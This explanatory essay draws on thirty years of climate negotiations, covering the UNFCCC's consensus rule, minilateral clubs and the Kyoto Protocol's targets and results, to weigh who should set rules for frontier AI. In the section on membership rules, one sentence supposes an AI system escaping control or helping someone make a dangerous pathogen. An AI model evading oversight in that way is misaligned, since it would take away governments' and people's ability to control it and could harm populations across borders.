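# Small groups or universal talks: what climate negotiations suggest about who should make rules for frontier AI

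## What are the two approaches, and what is the question for AI?

Every state contributes to climate change and suffers from it, but to very different degrees. Since the early 1990s, governments have negotiated about it in two kinds of setting. One is the universal forum, where any state can take part with equal formal standing. The main example is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The other is minilateralism, which limits negotiations to the few states thought necessary to solve a problem. For climate, these are the major emitters, the states (counting the EU as one) that together produce most greenhouse gas emissions.

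Governments face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few states hold most of the computing power these systems need, but a bad failure or misuse could harm any state. Over thirty years, climate negotiators have tried both approaches on a problem with roughly the same structure.

### How the UN climate convention works

Governments adopted the convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1994. A party is a state that has formally accepted the treaty, normally by ratifying it; the EU is also a party in its own right. *Borrowing the Rulebook*, written by Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch for the think tank Germanwatch in 2026, counts 198 parties. The United States is the only country that has announced it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It remains a party until its withdrawal takes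 effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026).

The UNFCCC is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate, but it sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 later set binding emissions targets for industrialised states. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC).

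Once a year the parties meet as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, the convention's highest body. According to the secretariat's guide for the people who chair the meetings (UNFCCC, 2025), the COP reviews how parties carry out the convention, makes recommendations, and creates and instructs subsidiary bodies. It can also open talks on a new treaty, as it did in 1995 with the process that led to Kyoto. The presidency normally rotates among five regional groups of states. Kyoto and Paris have their own governing bodies, which meet alongside the COP under the same president. A state that has joined the convention but not Kyoto or Paris may attend that treaty's meetings but has no say in the decisions.

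COP decisions generally do not legally bind states unless the treaty itself gives them that force, according to *Pocket Guide to UNFCCC Architecture and Processes* (2020) by Bondi Ogolla, a former legal director of the UNFCCC, and Fry, Tuvalu's former chief climate negotiator. States bind themselves by ratifying a treaty, and they do not ratify COP decisions, so these decisions carry mostly political weight.

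Nearly 200 delegations cannot draft a text together, so most of the bargaining happens in smaller groups. States form negotiating groups, such as the large bloc of developing countries known as the G77 and China, or the Alliance of Small Island States. When talks stall, the president may choose a few delegates who represent the range of interests, a format known as "Friends of the President". These small groups can write text but cannot adopt it, because the draft has to go back to a meeting where every party can object. The universal forum therefore differs from minilateralism in who has to agree to the final text, although both rely on small groups.

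### Equal seats, unequal duties

All parties to the convention can take part in negotiations, but their obligations differ under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share the task, but how much each should do depends on its contribution to the problem and its resources.

In 1992 negotiators turned the principle into lists, which Bondi Ogolla and Fry set out as follows:

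- All parties must compile inventories of their emissions, take measures to limit climate change and adapt to it, and report on what they do.
- Annex I parties, meaning the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992 plus the former communist economies in transition, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions and take the lead. The convention gave them a non-binding goal of returning to 1990 emission levels by 2000.
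- Annex II parties, the same industrialised countries without the economies in transition, must also provide money and help with technology for developing countries.

The lists reflected the world economy of 1992, and the convention had no regular procedure for reassessing which countries belonged on each. Zaki and colleagues write that the fixed lists became an obstacle in negotiations as large developing economies grew. The Paris Agreement loosened the lists. Every party now has to submit a pledge, and how demanding it should be depends on national circumstances.

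An AI treaty could admit every country and still place its heaviest obligations on a few of them.

### Why the talks run on consensus

COP decisions pass by consensus, which means a decision stands without a vote if no party formally objects. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces this practice, which the regime's founders did not choose, to a dispute that began before the first COP (Berlin, 1995) and has never ended.

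The convention required the first COP to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat modelled its draft on the rules of other environmental treaties. Under the draft's Rule 42, parties would try for consensus and, if every effort failed, decide by a two-thirds vote. Oil-exporting states, principally Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued that substantive decisions should require consensus, with no fallback vote. A stronger treaty was already in prospect, and a consensus rule would let these states block it. Depledge reports that US-based lobbyists with fossil fuel links advised them, at times by passing notes to delegates during meetings. In a separate dispute, donor countries, especially the US and France, wanted consensus on financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them.

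The Berlin meeting ended without agreement. Every COP since has applied the draft rules, except Rule 42, as though they were in force. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) still has that rule in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording that not everyone accepts, and gives two versions of its main paragraph. Alternative A allows the two-thirds vote as a last resort, while Alternative B requires consensus on all substantive matters except financial ones. Because neither is in force, consensus applies by default.

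Adopting a voting rule takes consensus, so any state that gains from being able to block decisions can also block the rule. The only way around this is to amend the convention, which a three-quarters majority can do. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed adding a voting rule this way. Governments would then have had to ratify the amendment individually, which could have left some parties under the new rule and others outside it. The proposal never gathered enough support. A separate agenda item on decision-making comes up every year. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report for the advocacy group Third World Network that parties again failed to agree on it in November 2026 and carried it over to the next session.

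### What an objection does

In the hall, the president announces the item, looks around for objections, says there are none and bangs a gavel, all within seconds. If a delegate speaks up, the UNFCCC secretariat advises the president to stop and ask whether this is a formal objection or only a statement of concern. A party with concerns can let the decision pass and record its reservations afterwards. If a party formally objects, the president cannot declare consensus, but may appeal to the objector to accept a recorded reservation, suspend the meeting for more talks, or put the item off to a later session.

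Practice has been less tidy than this guidance, because no text says how many objections it takes to break a consensus. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the COP overruled Bolivia, declaring that consensus did not mean unanimity. Two years later in Doha, the Qatari president brought down the gavel while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was plainly asking for the floor. The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025) reports that serious objections from one or two parties have rarely held up a decision in recent years. Objections from more parties, or from better-placed ones, can block a decision. Six states prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, as Depledge recounts. At COP31 in November 2026, the main political texts were not adopted after the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, although separate agenda items passed, according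 to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). An objector's size alone does not seem to decide the matter, since Russia was overruled despite being among the largest emitters.

Just Security's *W(h)ither Climate “Multilateralism”?* (2026) gives arguments for and against voting. Under a two-thirds rule, states that now simply refuse would have to bargain, which could produce stronger texts. But a state might not carry out a decision it had voted against, and if that state matters a great deal to the problem, the vote sends a weak signal. This objection probably matters more for AI than for climate, because a majority of small states could not switch off a data centre whose owner they had outvoted.

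### Three forms of minilateralism

People call almost any climate group smaller than the UNFCCC a "club", but these groups differ in what members have to give up, so three forms need separate names.

A discussion forum requires the least of its members. Governments compare positions and perhaps come to trust each other, but a member can ignore everything said there without breaking a promise.

In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) use the term "bargaining club" for a negotiating group that tries to agree on targets or measures. States get in because of their weight, which in climate means their emissions and economic power. With fewer parties, there are fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side-deals to strike. But because the group admits the most powerful states whether or not they want to do much, it usually settles on what the least willing of them will accept.

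From here on, "climate club" is used in a narrow sense, to mean a small group whose members accept climate duties and get benefits that outsiders don't, or avoid penalties that outsiders face. Members might get easier trade or access to technology, while states that stay out might face a tariff on their goods. The purpose is to stop free-riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Falkner and colleagues consider this the hardest form of club to set up, because governments must first agree on binding rules and on sanctions against those who break them.

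The typology also includes the "normative club", a coalition around a shared goal such as ending the use of coal. Any country can usually join one, however little it emits, so these clubs are not minilateral in the sense used here, even when they are small.

Small groups and the universal forum can exist side by side, and mostly have. Lee (2025), in *The UN climate process remains indispensable*, points out that the UNFCCC has not stopped narrower initiatives from growing up beside it. In order of their start, the main climate forums and meetings are:

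- 1992: the UNFCCC, open to all states; its first COP meets in 1995.
- 1997: the Kyoto Protocol, in force from 2005.
- 2006: the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, begun by Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States.
- 2007: the Major Economies Meeting, which becomes the Major Economies Forum in 2009, with 17 members.
- 2008: the first G20 leaders' summit; climate is one subject among many at these meetings.
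- 2009: COP15 in Copenhagen.
- 2015: the Paris Agreement, in force from 2016.
- 2017: the Ministerial on Climate Action, led by the EU, Canada and China.
- 2022: the Climate Club founded by the G7.
- 2026: a meeting on the transition away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, hosted by Colombia and the Netherlands.

### Who should decide on frontier AI?

Developers train and run frontier AI on large amounts of computing power, or compute, mainly in the form of specialised chips in data centres. The major compute holders are the states that own, host or have legal control over most of it. These roles can be split among states. For example, a company from one state may own chips located in a second, while a third controls exports of the equipment needed to make more of them. Emissions are simpler to assign because the usual accounts attribute them to the territory where they occur.

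There are two competing rules for deciding which states should take part in negotiations. Under the first, capability-holder membership, the states able to build or stop the technology should decide on it. The best argument for this rule is practical, since a limit on frontier AI works only if the states with frontier compute observe it. States without such compute have nothing to restrain, so including them adds demands to the negotiations and may add no control over the technology. One person whom Falkner and colleagues interviewed about climate clubs liked the idea of a small group for this reason, provided that it covered 80% of global emissions. Secrecy is another reason to keep an AI group small. Checking that a state keeps to a limit may require inspecting commercial or military facilities, and governments would probably allow fewer than 197 partners to do that.

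The all-affected principle, from democratic theory, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If an AI system escapes control or helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the damage could spread beyond the country that built it. The builders keep most of the gains but share the risk with everyone else, so if they decide alone, they have reason to accept more risk than others would. Leaving states out also has a practical drawback, because they then have less reason to apply the rules, and some could later host the data centres that the rules were meant to limit. That would be leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply.

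Neither rule settles how a body should work once its members are chosen. A body can give every member a say without giving each one a veto, and the climate convention has long given every country a seat while placing duties mainly on some. The AI forums that have met since 2023 already differ in whom they admit. Whether climate can help to choose between them depends on two questions: which of the climate approaches delivered results that would not have come about without it, and whether the major compute holders are enough like the major emitters for the answer to apply to AI.

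## Why did some argue that only the largest emitters need to agree?

By 2009 the United States had stayed out of Kyoto, and the protocol set no binding targets for China or India. Some writers blamed this on the number of states in the negotiations. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), but the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. *Foreign Policy* published his essay *Minilateralism* in June 2009, six months before the Copenhagen conference.

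Naím pointed out that governments had reached no global trade deal since 1994 and no significant agreement on nuclear proliferation since 1995. He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem, which he called the "magic number". He put it at about a dozen for African poverty and 21 for nuclear proliferation. For climate it was about 20, because the top 20 polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions.

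He expected the uninvited countries to call this undemocratic. His answer was that a deal among a few states would end the deadlock and that broader agreements could build on it. He also said that any other country could join if it accepted the original group's rules. Neither answer gives outsiders a say in writing those rules. Nor does he explain why the 20 would agree. Countries count toward the magic number because of their effect on the problem, and a country can have a large effect without wanting to solve it.

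### Victor's dozen

The political scientist David Victor developed the idea more fully in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or longer, so just stopping the build-up requires cutting world emissions by about half. No country can do that alone, and each will watch what the other big emitters do before it takes on heavy costs. Deep cuts also mean rebuilding energy systems, so even a well-meaning government can't know in advance how much it will cut emissions.

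Victor thought this made universal binding treaties a very bad way to start. In his view, they ask governments to make promises they can't credibly make, and they let unwilling countries avoid doing more than the least that everyone will accept. He wanted negotiators to begin with what countries were willing and able to do at home, and with the countries that mattered most. For emissions, he wrote, "only a dozen or so really matter".

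Victor divided these countries into enthusiastic ones, which would spend their own money on cutting emissions, and reluctant ones such as China and India, which would act mainly where it suited other national goals. Funding or the threat of trade penalties might change a reluctant government's mind. In *The New Politics of Climate Change*, an essay based on a 2010 lecture, he also recommended contingent promises, in which a government states what it will do anyway and what more it would do if others matched it. For example, the EU had offered to cut emissions by 20%, or by 30% if other nations followed suit.

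Victor's twelve, with the EU counted as one, produced 77% of carbon dioxide emissions, but they were not the twelve largest emitters. He left out Russia, which emitted more than India by his own figures, because it exported a lot of fossil fuel and its government faced little public pressure to cut emissions. He also thought that every government would have to take part eventually. If China accepted costly limits and its neighbours did not, investment and jobs could move to Vietnam or Thailand. He therefore argued that the largest emitters should agree first, which is a weaker claim than that only they need to agree.

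### Three reasons for a smaller group

Other writers proposed groups of anywhere from twenty members down to two, the United States and China. They differed on size partly because they wanted the group to do different things. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, separates three rationales:

- **Easier bargaining.** Besides having fewer interests to reconcile, a few governments meeting in private have less reason to posture for an audience.
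- **Club benefits.** This is the climate club in the narrow sense, which makes joining pay. The economist William Nordhaus's version relies on a tariff on outsiders' goods.
- **Matching the regime to real power.** Powerful states may lose interest in a body where many weaker ones can block them. A privileged place, in return for accepting special responsibilities, might keep them committed. The UN Security Council's veto and the International Monetary Fund's weighted votes are existing privileges of this kind.

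Each rationale calls for a different membership. Using a small group to make bargaining easier is most useful if the group includes every powerful state, even reluctant ones. Club benefits, which only members receive, work best among states that already want to act. A group meant to reconcile powerful states with the universal forum needs to include some weaker states, or the states left out won't accept the group.

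The argument from power has another problem. Writing in July 2015, Falkner found that the major emitters other than the EU did not particularly want an exclusive right to decide. They wanted to set their own targets, and a universal forum could let them do that just as well. The Paris Agreement let them do so five months later.

### The bargaining arithmetic

Some argued that small groups can bargain more easily because the number of pairs of members grows much faster than the membership. A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The Major Economies Forum, with 17 members, has 136 pairs. The climate convention, with 198 parties, has 19,503, or about 143 times as many pairs for about twelve times as many members. If every pair had to settle its differences separately, the universal talks would take far longer.

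A similar calculation applies to objections. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, a group of 17 would have no objections 84% of the time, and a group of 198 only 14% of the time.

Both calculations treat the parties as separate negotiators, but most of them bargain in blocs. The Least Developed Countries Group divides the strands of the talks among its members and coordinates a common position, according to DDRN's *Power and Participation in Climate Negotiations*. At COP30 in 2025, the group proposed tripling the money for adapting to climate change, and other groups took up the idea, according to IIED's *The power of the process*. If the 198 parties spoke through 15 blocs, there would be 105 pairs, fewer than in the Major Economies Forum.

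That figure makes negotiating in the universal forum look easier than it is. Members of a bloc first have to agree among themselves, a small island state can belong to several blocs at once, and every party keeps its own right to object. But the real number of bargaining relationships is still far below 19,503. The 14% is also too pessimistic, because states with similar interests tend to object together and COP presidents have sometimes overruled a lone objector.

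The count of country pairs also gives every pair the same weight, even though some, such as Bolivia and Latvia, have little to settle with each other. The United States and China have much more to settle, and they would be in almost any proposed group. One of the main disputes after Kyoto was how to divide emissions cuts between industrialised countries and large developing ones, whose emissions were rising fast. Major emitters were on both sides of that dispute, so limiting the talks to a smaller group would remove thousands of easy pairs but keep the difficult ones.

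### A small group still has to decide who pays

Supporters of small groups often point to trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began with 23 countries and completed five rounds of talks in its first twenty years. By April 2015 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 members. A small climate group, they suggest, might also grow to include nearly every country.

Falkner thinks the comparison with trade talks fails because the members stood to gain different things. Countries that cut tariffs together got better access to each other's markets fairly soon, and they could deny that access to outsiders. Countries that cut emissions pay now for a benefit that comes later and goes to everyone. Each large emitter would prefer the others to pay, however many countries took part. At Copenhagen a small group of leaders produced a text after two weeks of stalled talks,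 but Falkner argues that they managed it by avoiding the question of how to divide the cuts. Leaving out the reluctant countries would make agreement easier, but the agreement would not cover their emissions.

This objection weakens if countries profit from cutting their own emissions, and Falkner cites research suggesting that low-carbon investment is increasingly profitable for the country that makes it. But a country that profits from its own cuts has reason to make them even without a club.

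He does think small groups can help prepare wider agreements. The United States and China announced emissions plans in November 2014 after nine months of bilateral talks, and many observers thought this improved the chances of success in Paris. But the two governments were preparing for a universal meeting, not trying to replace it. For AI, too, a small group will help only if the main obstacle is the number of negotiators. If the major compute holders disagree about which of them should give up an advantage, they will still disagree in a smaller group.

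### Would the largest emitters write rules to suit themselves?

A week after Naím's essay, *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Naím and his first critics had almost entirely ignored legality and which norms should apply. In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, Eckersley (2012) called a group confined to the major emitters "elitist, procedurally unjust, and likely to be self-serving".

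The early small forums give the last charge some support. McGee's *Exclusive Minilateralism* points out that the United States and Australia started several of them. Both governments had opposed binding emissions targets for most of the preceding decade. But this may reflect the founders more than small groups in general.

Eckersley thought the universal talks, as they stood, were unlikely to produce a treaty in time, so she proposed a climate council of "the most capable, the most responsible, and the most vulnerable" states. In Falkner's account of the plan, the council could have between eight and 23 members. The members would work out a deal among themselves and then take it to the full membership of the convention, to which the council would be accountable.

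This would make a small group fairer, but perhaps no more effective. Falkner objects that adding vulnerable states would bring the universal forum's disputes into the council. If the COP then has to adopt the council's deal by consensus, the states that block agreements now could block that one too. If consensus isn't required, developing countries would probably resist, as they have resisted other departures from consensus. Versions of the idea are still under discussion, and the UN University's policy research centre, UNU-CPR (2025), lists a new independent body or UN council as one of three broad approaches to reform.

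Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024) reply directly to Eckersley in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*. They defend a club started by enthusiastic countries and open to any country that accepts its duties, such as spending 1% of its GDP each year on cutting emissions. They find the club's exclusiveness easier to justify than penalties on countries that stay out, because outsiders can choose to join. They would accept proportionate penalties from a club that respects basic human rights, has integrity as an institution and follows sound procedures. The only condition they consider strictly necessary is that the club provides a benefit compared with having no such institution.

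They argue that a group need not be democratic to deserve support. They imagine Russia, China and Iran agreeing to substantial nuclear disarmament, offering trade deals to other nuclear powers that join and imposing mild sanctions on those that don't. They write that it would be odd to call that club illegitimate merely because it was undemocratic. This defence depends on results, so a group of major emitters that keeps others out and then agrees on very little could not use it.

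### What officials and the public think

Even a group that deserves support may not get it. Falkner and colleagues interviewed 24 people between April and July 2020, including 14 diplomats. Seventeen had not heard of climate clubs, so the interviewers described the strict version, with penalties, and asked again. Some interviewees liked that a club could avoid the consensus rule. Others feared that it would distract from the UN talks or encourage protectionism, and some expected countries to form rival clubs.

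The sample was small and included nobody from China. The results also bear more on penalties than on Naím's proposal, which had none. Huseby and colleagues report that, across the wider research, small climate groups get modest support at best from elites and the public. Limited support need not stop a few large emitters from making a deal among themselves, but it would matter more if other countries were supposed to join later, as Naím and Victor both intended.

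### The clubs that exist

Charlotte Unger's *Climate club politics* (2026) reviews 136 publications found by searching for the term "climate club". Most of the academic ones are economic studies. Most of the 136 publications analyse a hypothetical club, and only about 10% mention justice or equity. Unger found no existing club that has the binding rules and sanctions of Nordhaus's design, and none that imposes a climate tariff. The EU has a carbon charge on imports, but she counts this as a domestic policy.

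Unger calls almost any voluntary climate alliance a "club," so most of her examples are not climate clubs in the narrow sense. These alliances mainly share technical knowledge, train officials and draw attention to neglected subjects. One study she cites examined 93 of them and found that numerical goals were rare. Another found that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal in their energy mix when they joined or were already well into phasing it out. Such an alliance can report high compliance without having changed much.

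The alliances also tend to grow. The Climate Club started with the G7 and grew to 46 members, partly because Germany recruited countries from the Global South to make it more representative. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which works on pollutants such as methane, has 223 members, many of them not states. Some members told researchers that agreeing on common objectives became harder as the coalition grew. An alliance that expands to win acceptance can therefore lose the easier bargaining it started small to get.

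Some small groups could still greatly affect outsiders. Between 2021 and 2024 the EU and the United States negotiated, but did not conclude, a steel and aluminium arrangement that would have defined "clean" steel and taxed imports above a set level of emissions. Unger argues that if they had concluded it, their definition could have become the world standard, because exporters outside the talks depend on those two markets.

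Unger concedes that the existing alliances are not a fair test of the economists' theory, because none of them follows it. Their modest results therefore don't show that a club with real penalties would fail. But governments have known about designs for such clubs for years and have kept choosing voluntary alliances, which are easy to join and rarely conflict with domestic policy.

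## What did the Kyoto Protocol achieve, and why did large emitters leave?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the only climate treaty to have set binding limits on countries' total greenhouse gas emissions. Governments negotiated it in talks open to all countries, but it set limits for only 38, all industrialised.

### How the protocol worked

Annex B of UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* gives each of these countries its own emissions target, usually measured against 1990. The EU had to cut emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia and New Zealand only had to keep theirs at or below 1990 levels. Together, the targets amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels. They applied to average emissions from 2008 to 2012, so a single cold winter would not decide whether a country complied.

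Each country received an allowance for every tonne it could emit over the five years. At the end it had to hold an allowance or a credit for every tonne it had actually emitted. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, describe four ways in which countries could make this cheaper:

- A group of countries could pool their targets. The EU did this, so Germany had to cut by 21% while Spain could emit 15% more than in 1990.
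- A country could buy spare allowances from another country with a target.
- It could pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target. The host gave up the same number of allowances, so the overall limit stayed the same.
- Under the Clean Development Mechanism, it could pay for a project in a developing country, which earned new credits. These credits raised the total that industrialised countries could emit, so the projects had to produce cuts that would not have happened otherwise.

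A compliance committee handled countries that missed their targets or reported badly. Its enforcement branch could decide by a three-quarters vote, so one objection could not stop it. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading over faults in its reporting. If a country exceeded its allowances and credits, the excess plus 30% was deducted from its allocation for the next period. But this penalty only worked on countries that accepted a target for that period, and no country had to accept one. Any party could leave the protocol on a year's notice after three years of membership.

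The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36.1% of that total and Russia 17.4%. After the US refused to ratify, the other industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, but only 46.5% without Russia, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, six months after the EU had accepted terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. An AI treaty that could not take effect until states with a fixed share of the world's compute had ratified it would give the largest holders similar leverage.

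### Who refused, and what reasons they gave

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference began, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. It did not bind the president, but the US could not ratify a treaty without two-thirds of the Senate's votes. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, saying that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would damage the economy.

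Australia also refused to ratify until its government changed in 2007. In the meantime it helped the United States start the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which many saw as an alternative to Kyoto.

Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 but missed its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and said that a treaty without limits for the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

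Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused targets for its second period, 2013 to 2020. Japan announced this at the 2010 talks in Cancún, arguing that it made no sense to extend a treaty that did not limit the two largest emitters. Russia made a similar argument. New Zealand, a small emitter, chose in 2012 to make a pledge under the convention instead, as the large emitters outside Kyoto had done.

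Each refusal reduced the share of world emissions that the targets covered. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the 38 countries produced 39% of world greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, or 24% without the United States and Canada. The usual estimate for the second period is about 15%. The amendment that created the second period took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*).

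### Why every remaining country complied

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final figures for the 36 countries that fully participated in the first period. All 36 complied, but nine of them, including Japan and Spain, did so by using allowances or credits to cover emissions above their targets.

As a group they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Most of that margin came from the collapse of industry in the former communist countries. Emissions there fell steeply between 1990 and 1997, but the targets used the earlier, higher level as the baseline. Russia, Ukraine and others therefore received far more allowances than they needed, which critics called "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate this surplus at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Without it, the group would have met its overall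 target only narrowly.

According to Morel and Shishlov, the negotiators knew about this surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it. When the US stayed out, the market lost its main buyer. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes modelling studies in which the Russian and Ukrainian surplus roughly matched the shortfall in Europe, Japan, Canada and elsewhere. In some of those studies, allowances kept a positive price because the sellers held some back.

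Morel and Shishlov also estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part and the former communist countries had received no hot air, the group would have missed its target by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. The Clean Development Mechanism, at the size it had reached, could not have filled that gap. The financial crisis also made the targets easier to meet, because developed countries' annual emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

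A perfect compliance record is therefore weak evidence that Kyoto changed what countries did. To find out whether it did, researchers have to estimate what those countries would have emitted without it.

### Did the targets reduce emissions?

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, studied 15 large Western emitters. For each, they built a "synthetic" country, a weighted average of places without Kyoto targets. They chose weights that made the synthetic country match the real one as closely as possible before ratification, in emissions and in features such as economic growth. Kyoto's estimated effect in any later year is the real country's emissions minus the synthetic country's. They made this comparison once using other fairly rich countries and once using US states, whose earlier emissions had followed a more similar path.

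Almer and Winkler ran the same test on places without targets, where the true effect should be zero, to see how large a gap could arise by chance. They counted a result as significant only if it stood out more than all 19 of the best-matched of these cases. In their main results, the only reduction that passed was a 12% drop in Belgium in 2005. Several countries, including Norway and Spain, emitted significantly more than their synthetic versions for several years. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

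In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) found that emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. She used a related method, but estimated one effect for the whole group. The method uses countries without targets to estimate how shared influences changed emissions over time, then predicts the emissions those influences would have produced in countries with targets. In Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was a success*, she argues that studying countries separately gives the wrong picture because Kyoto was a collective agreement.

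Errors in single-country estimates are another reason to look at the group. Even before ratification, emissions in Almer and Winkler's synthetic countries, which were built from US states, typically differed from those in the real countries by 2% to 12% of the ratification-year level, so a 7% reduction in one country could easily go undetected. But Almer and Winkler also compared averages across their countries and still found no reduction.

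Using US states as the comparison may have hidden a reduction in emissions. In the late 2000s American power stations began switching from coal to cheap shale gas, which lowered US emissions for reasons unrelated to climate treaties. That would have made countries with Kyoto targets look worse by comparison. But the switch to gas can't explain why comparisons with other countries showed no significant reductions either.

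Even if countries cut emissions at home, they may have imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr studied the carbon footprints of 40 countries, which include emissions from making imports and exclude those from making exports. Governments that already planned to cut emissions may have been more likely to ratify, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To account for this, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification, assuming that membership itself did not affect emissions. They estimated that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but left footprints unchanged.

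In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) then examined trade between pairs of countries. Having a target raised the carbon content of a country's imports from countries without one by about 8%. They found robust signs of leakage in at least five of the 12 industries they studied, including basic metals and paper.

Both studies use data that end in 2007, before the target period began, so they can only show early effects. Most countries also ratified in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, and Chinese exports would have surged anyway. The second study reduces this problem by controlling for whatever affected each country's trade in a given year. Membership in the court is also an imperfect way to isolate Kyoto's effect, because many members were EU countries that had other climate policies.

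Nguyen and colleagues report that emissions were about 9% lower after ratification, and they find no clear effect from the second commitment period. But their study can't show what the targets achieved, because it treats any country that ratified as affected by Kyoto, and most of those countries had no target.

The EU's carbon market was one policy that helped countries meet their Kyoto targets. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that it prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016. That was almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto, although the EU might have set up a carbon market without the protocol.

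Kyoto probably modestly reduced emissions in some of the countries that kept their targets, but leakage offset at least part of that reduction. World carbon dioxide emissions still grew by about a third between 1995 and 2007.

### The US exits from Paris and the convention

The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the climate convention, in 1992, according to Carbon Brief. It later joined the Paris Agreement and has since left it twice. The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the US returned on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the US notified the United Nations.

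On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UNFCCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). At first it was unclear whether the US would formally leave the convention. Just Security pointed out in a legal analysis that the order defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" UN bodies, which a government can do while remaining a party.

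The United Nations dates the formal notice of US withdrawal from the convention to 27 February 2026. Under Article 25, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if the notice gives a later date. The US exit therefore takes effect on 27 February 2027.

From then on, the convention will no longer require the US to report its emissions or help fund climate action in developing countries, and the US will be able to attend COPs only as an observer. The secretariat could also lose a contributor that has typically provided 22% of its budget, according to Nukta's *UN confirms US withdrawal from Paris agreement*.

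Rejoining the Paris Agreement will be harder for the United States than it was in 2021, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A future president would first have to bring the country back into the convention, and US lawyers disagree about whether this would need a new Senate vote.

### What caused the exits?

The governments that refused Kyoto targets mostly complained that their competitors had none. They had some reason to worry about leakage, since a factory facing stricter rules could lose business to one abroad. But the EU faced the same competition and kept its targets through both commitment periods. Competitors' lack of targets under Kyoto also can't explain why the United States left the Paris Agreement, which requires every party to make a pledge.

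Kyoto's binding targets mattered most clearly in Canada's case, because Canada could avoid a large bill by leaving. Under a voluntary pledge, it could have missed its target and stayed. But Russia refused a second target even though its huge surplus of allowances meant that complying would have cost it little. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement, which does not legally require countries to meet the targets they choose, and is leaving a convention that sets no binding limits.

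Some governments may have objected more to giving up control than to any particular target. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, note that Kyoto and the International Criminal Court both raised concerns about national sovereignty. The United States joined neither. But Canada, Japan and New Zealand joined the court and still gave up Kyoto targets, so a general dislike of international commitments does not fully explain why countries left.

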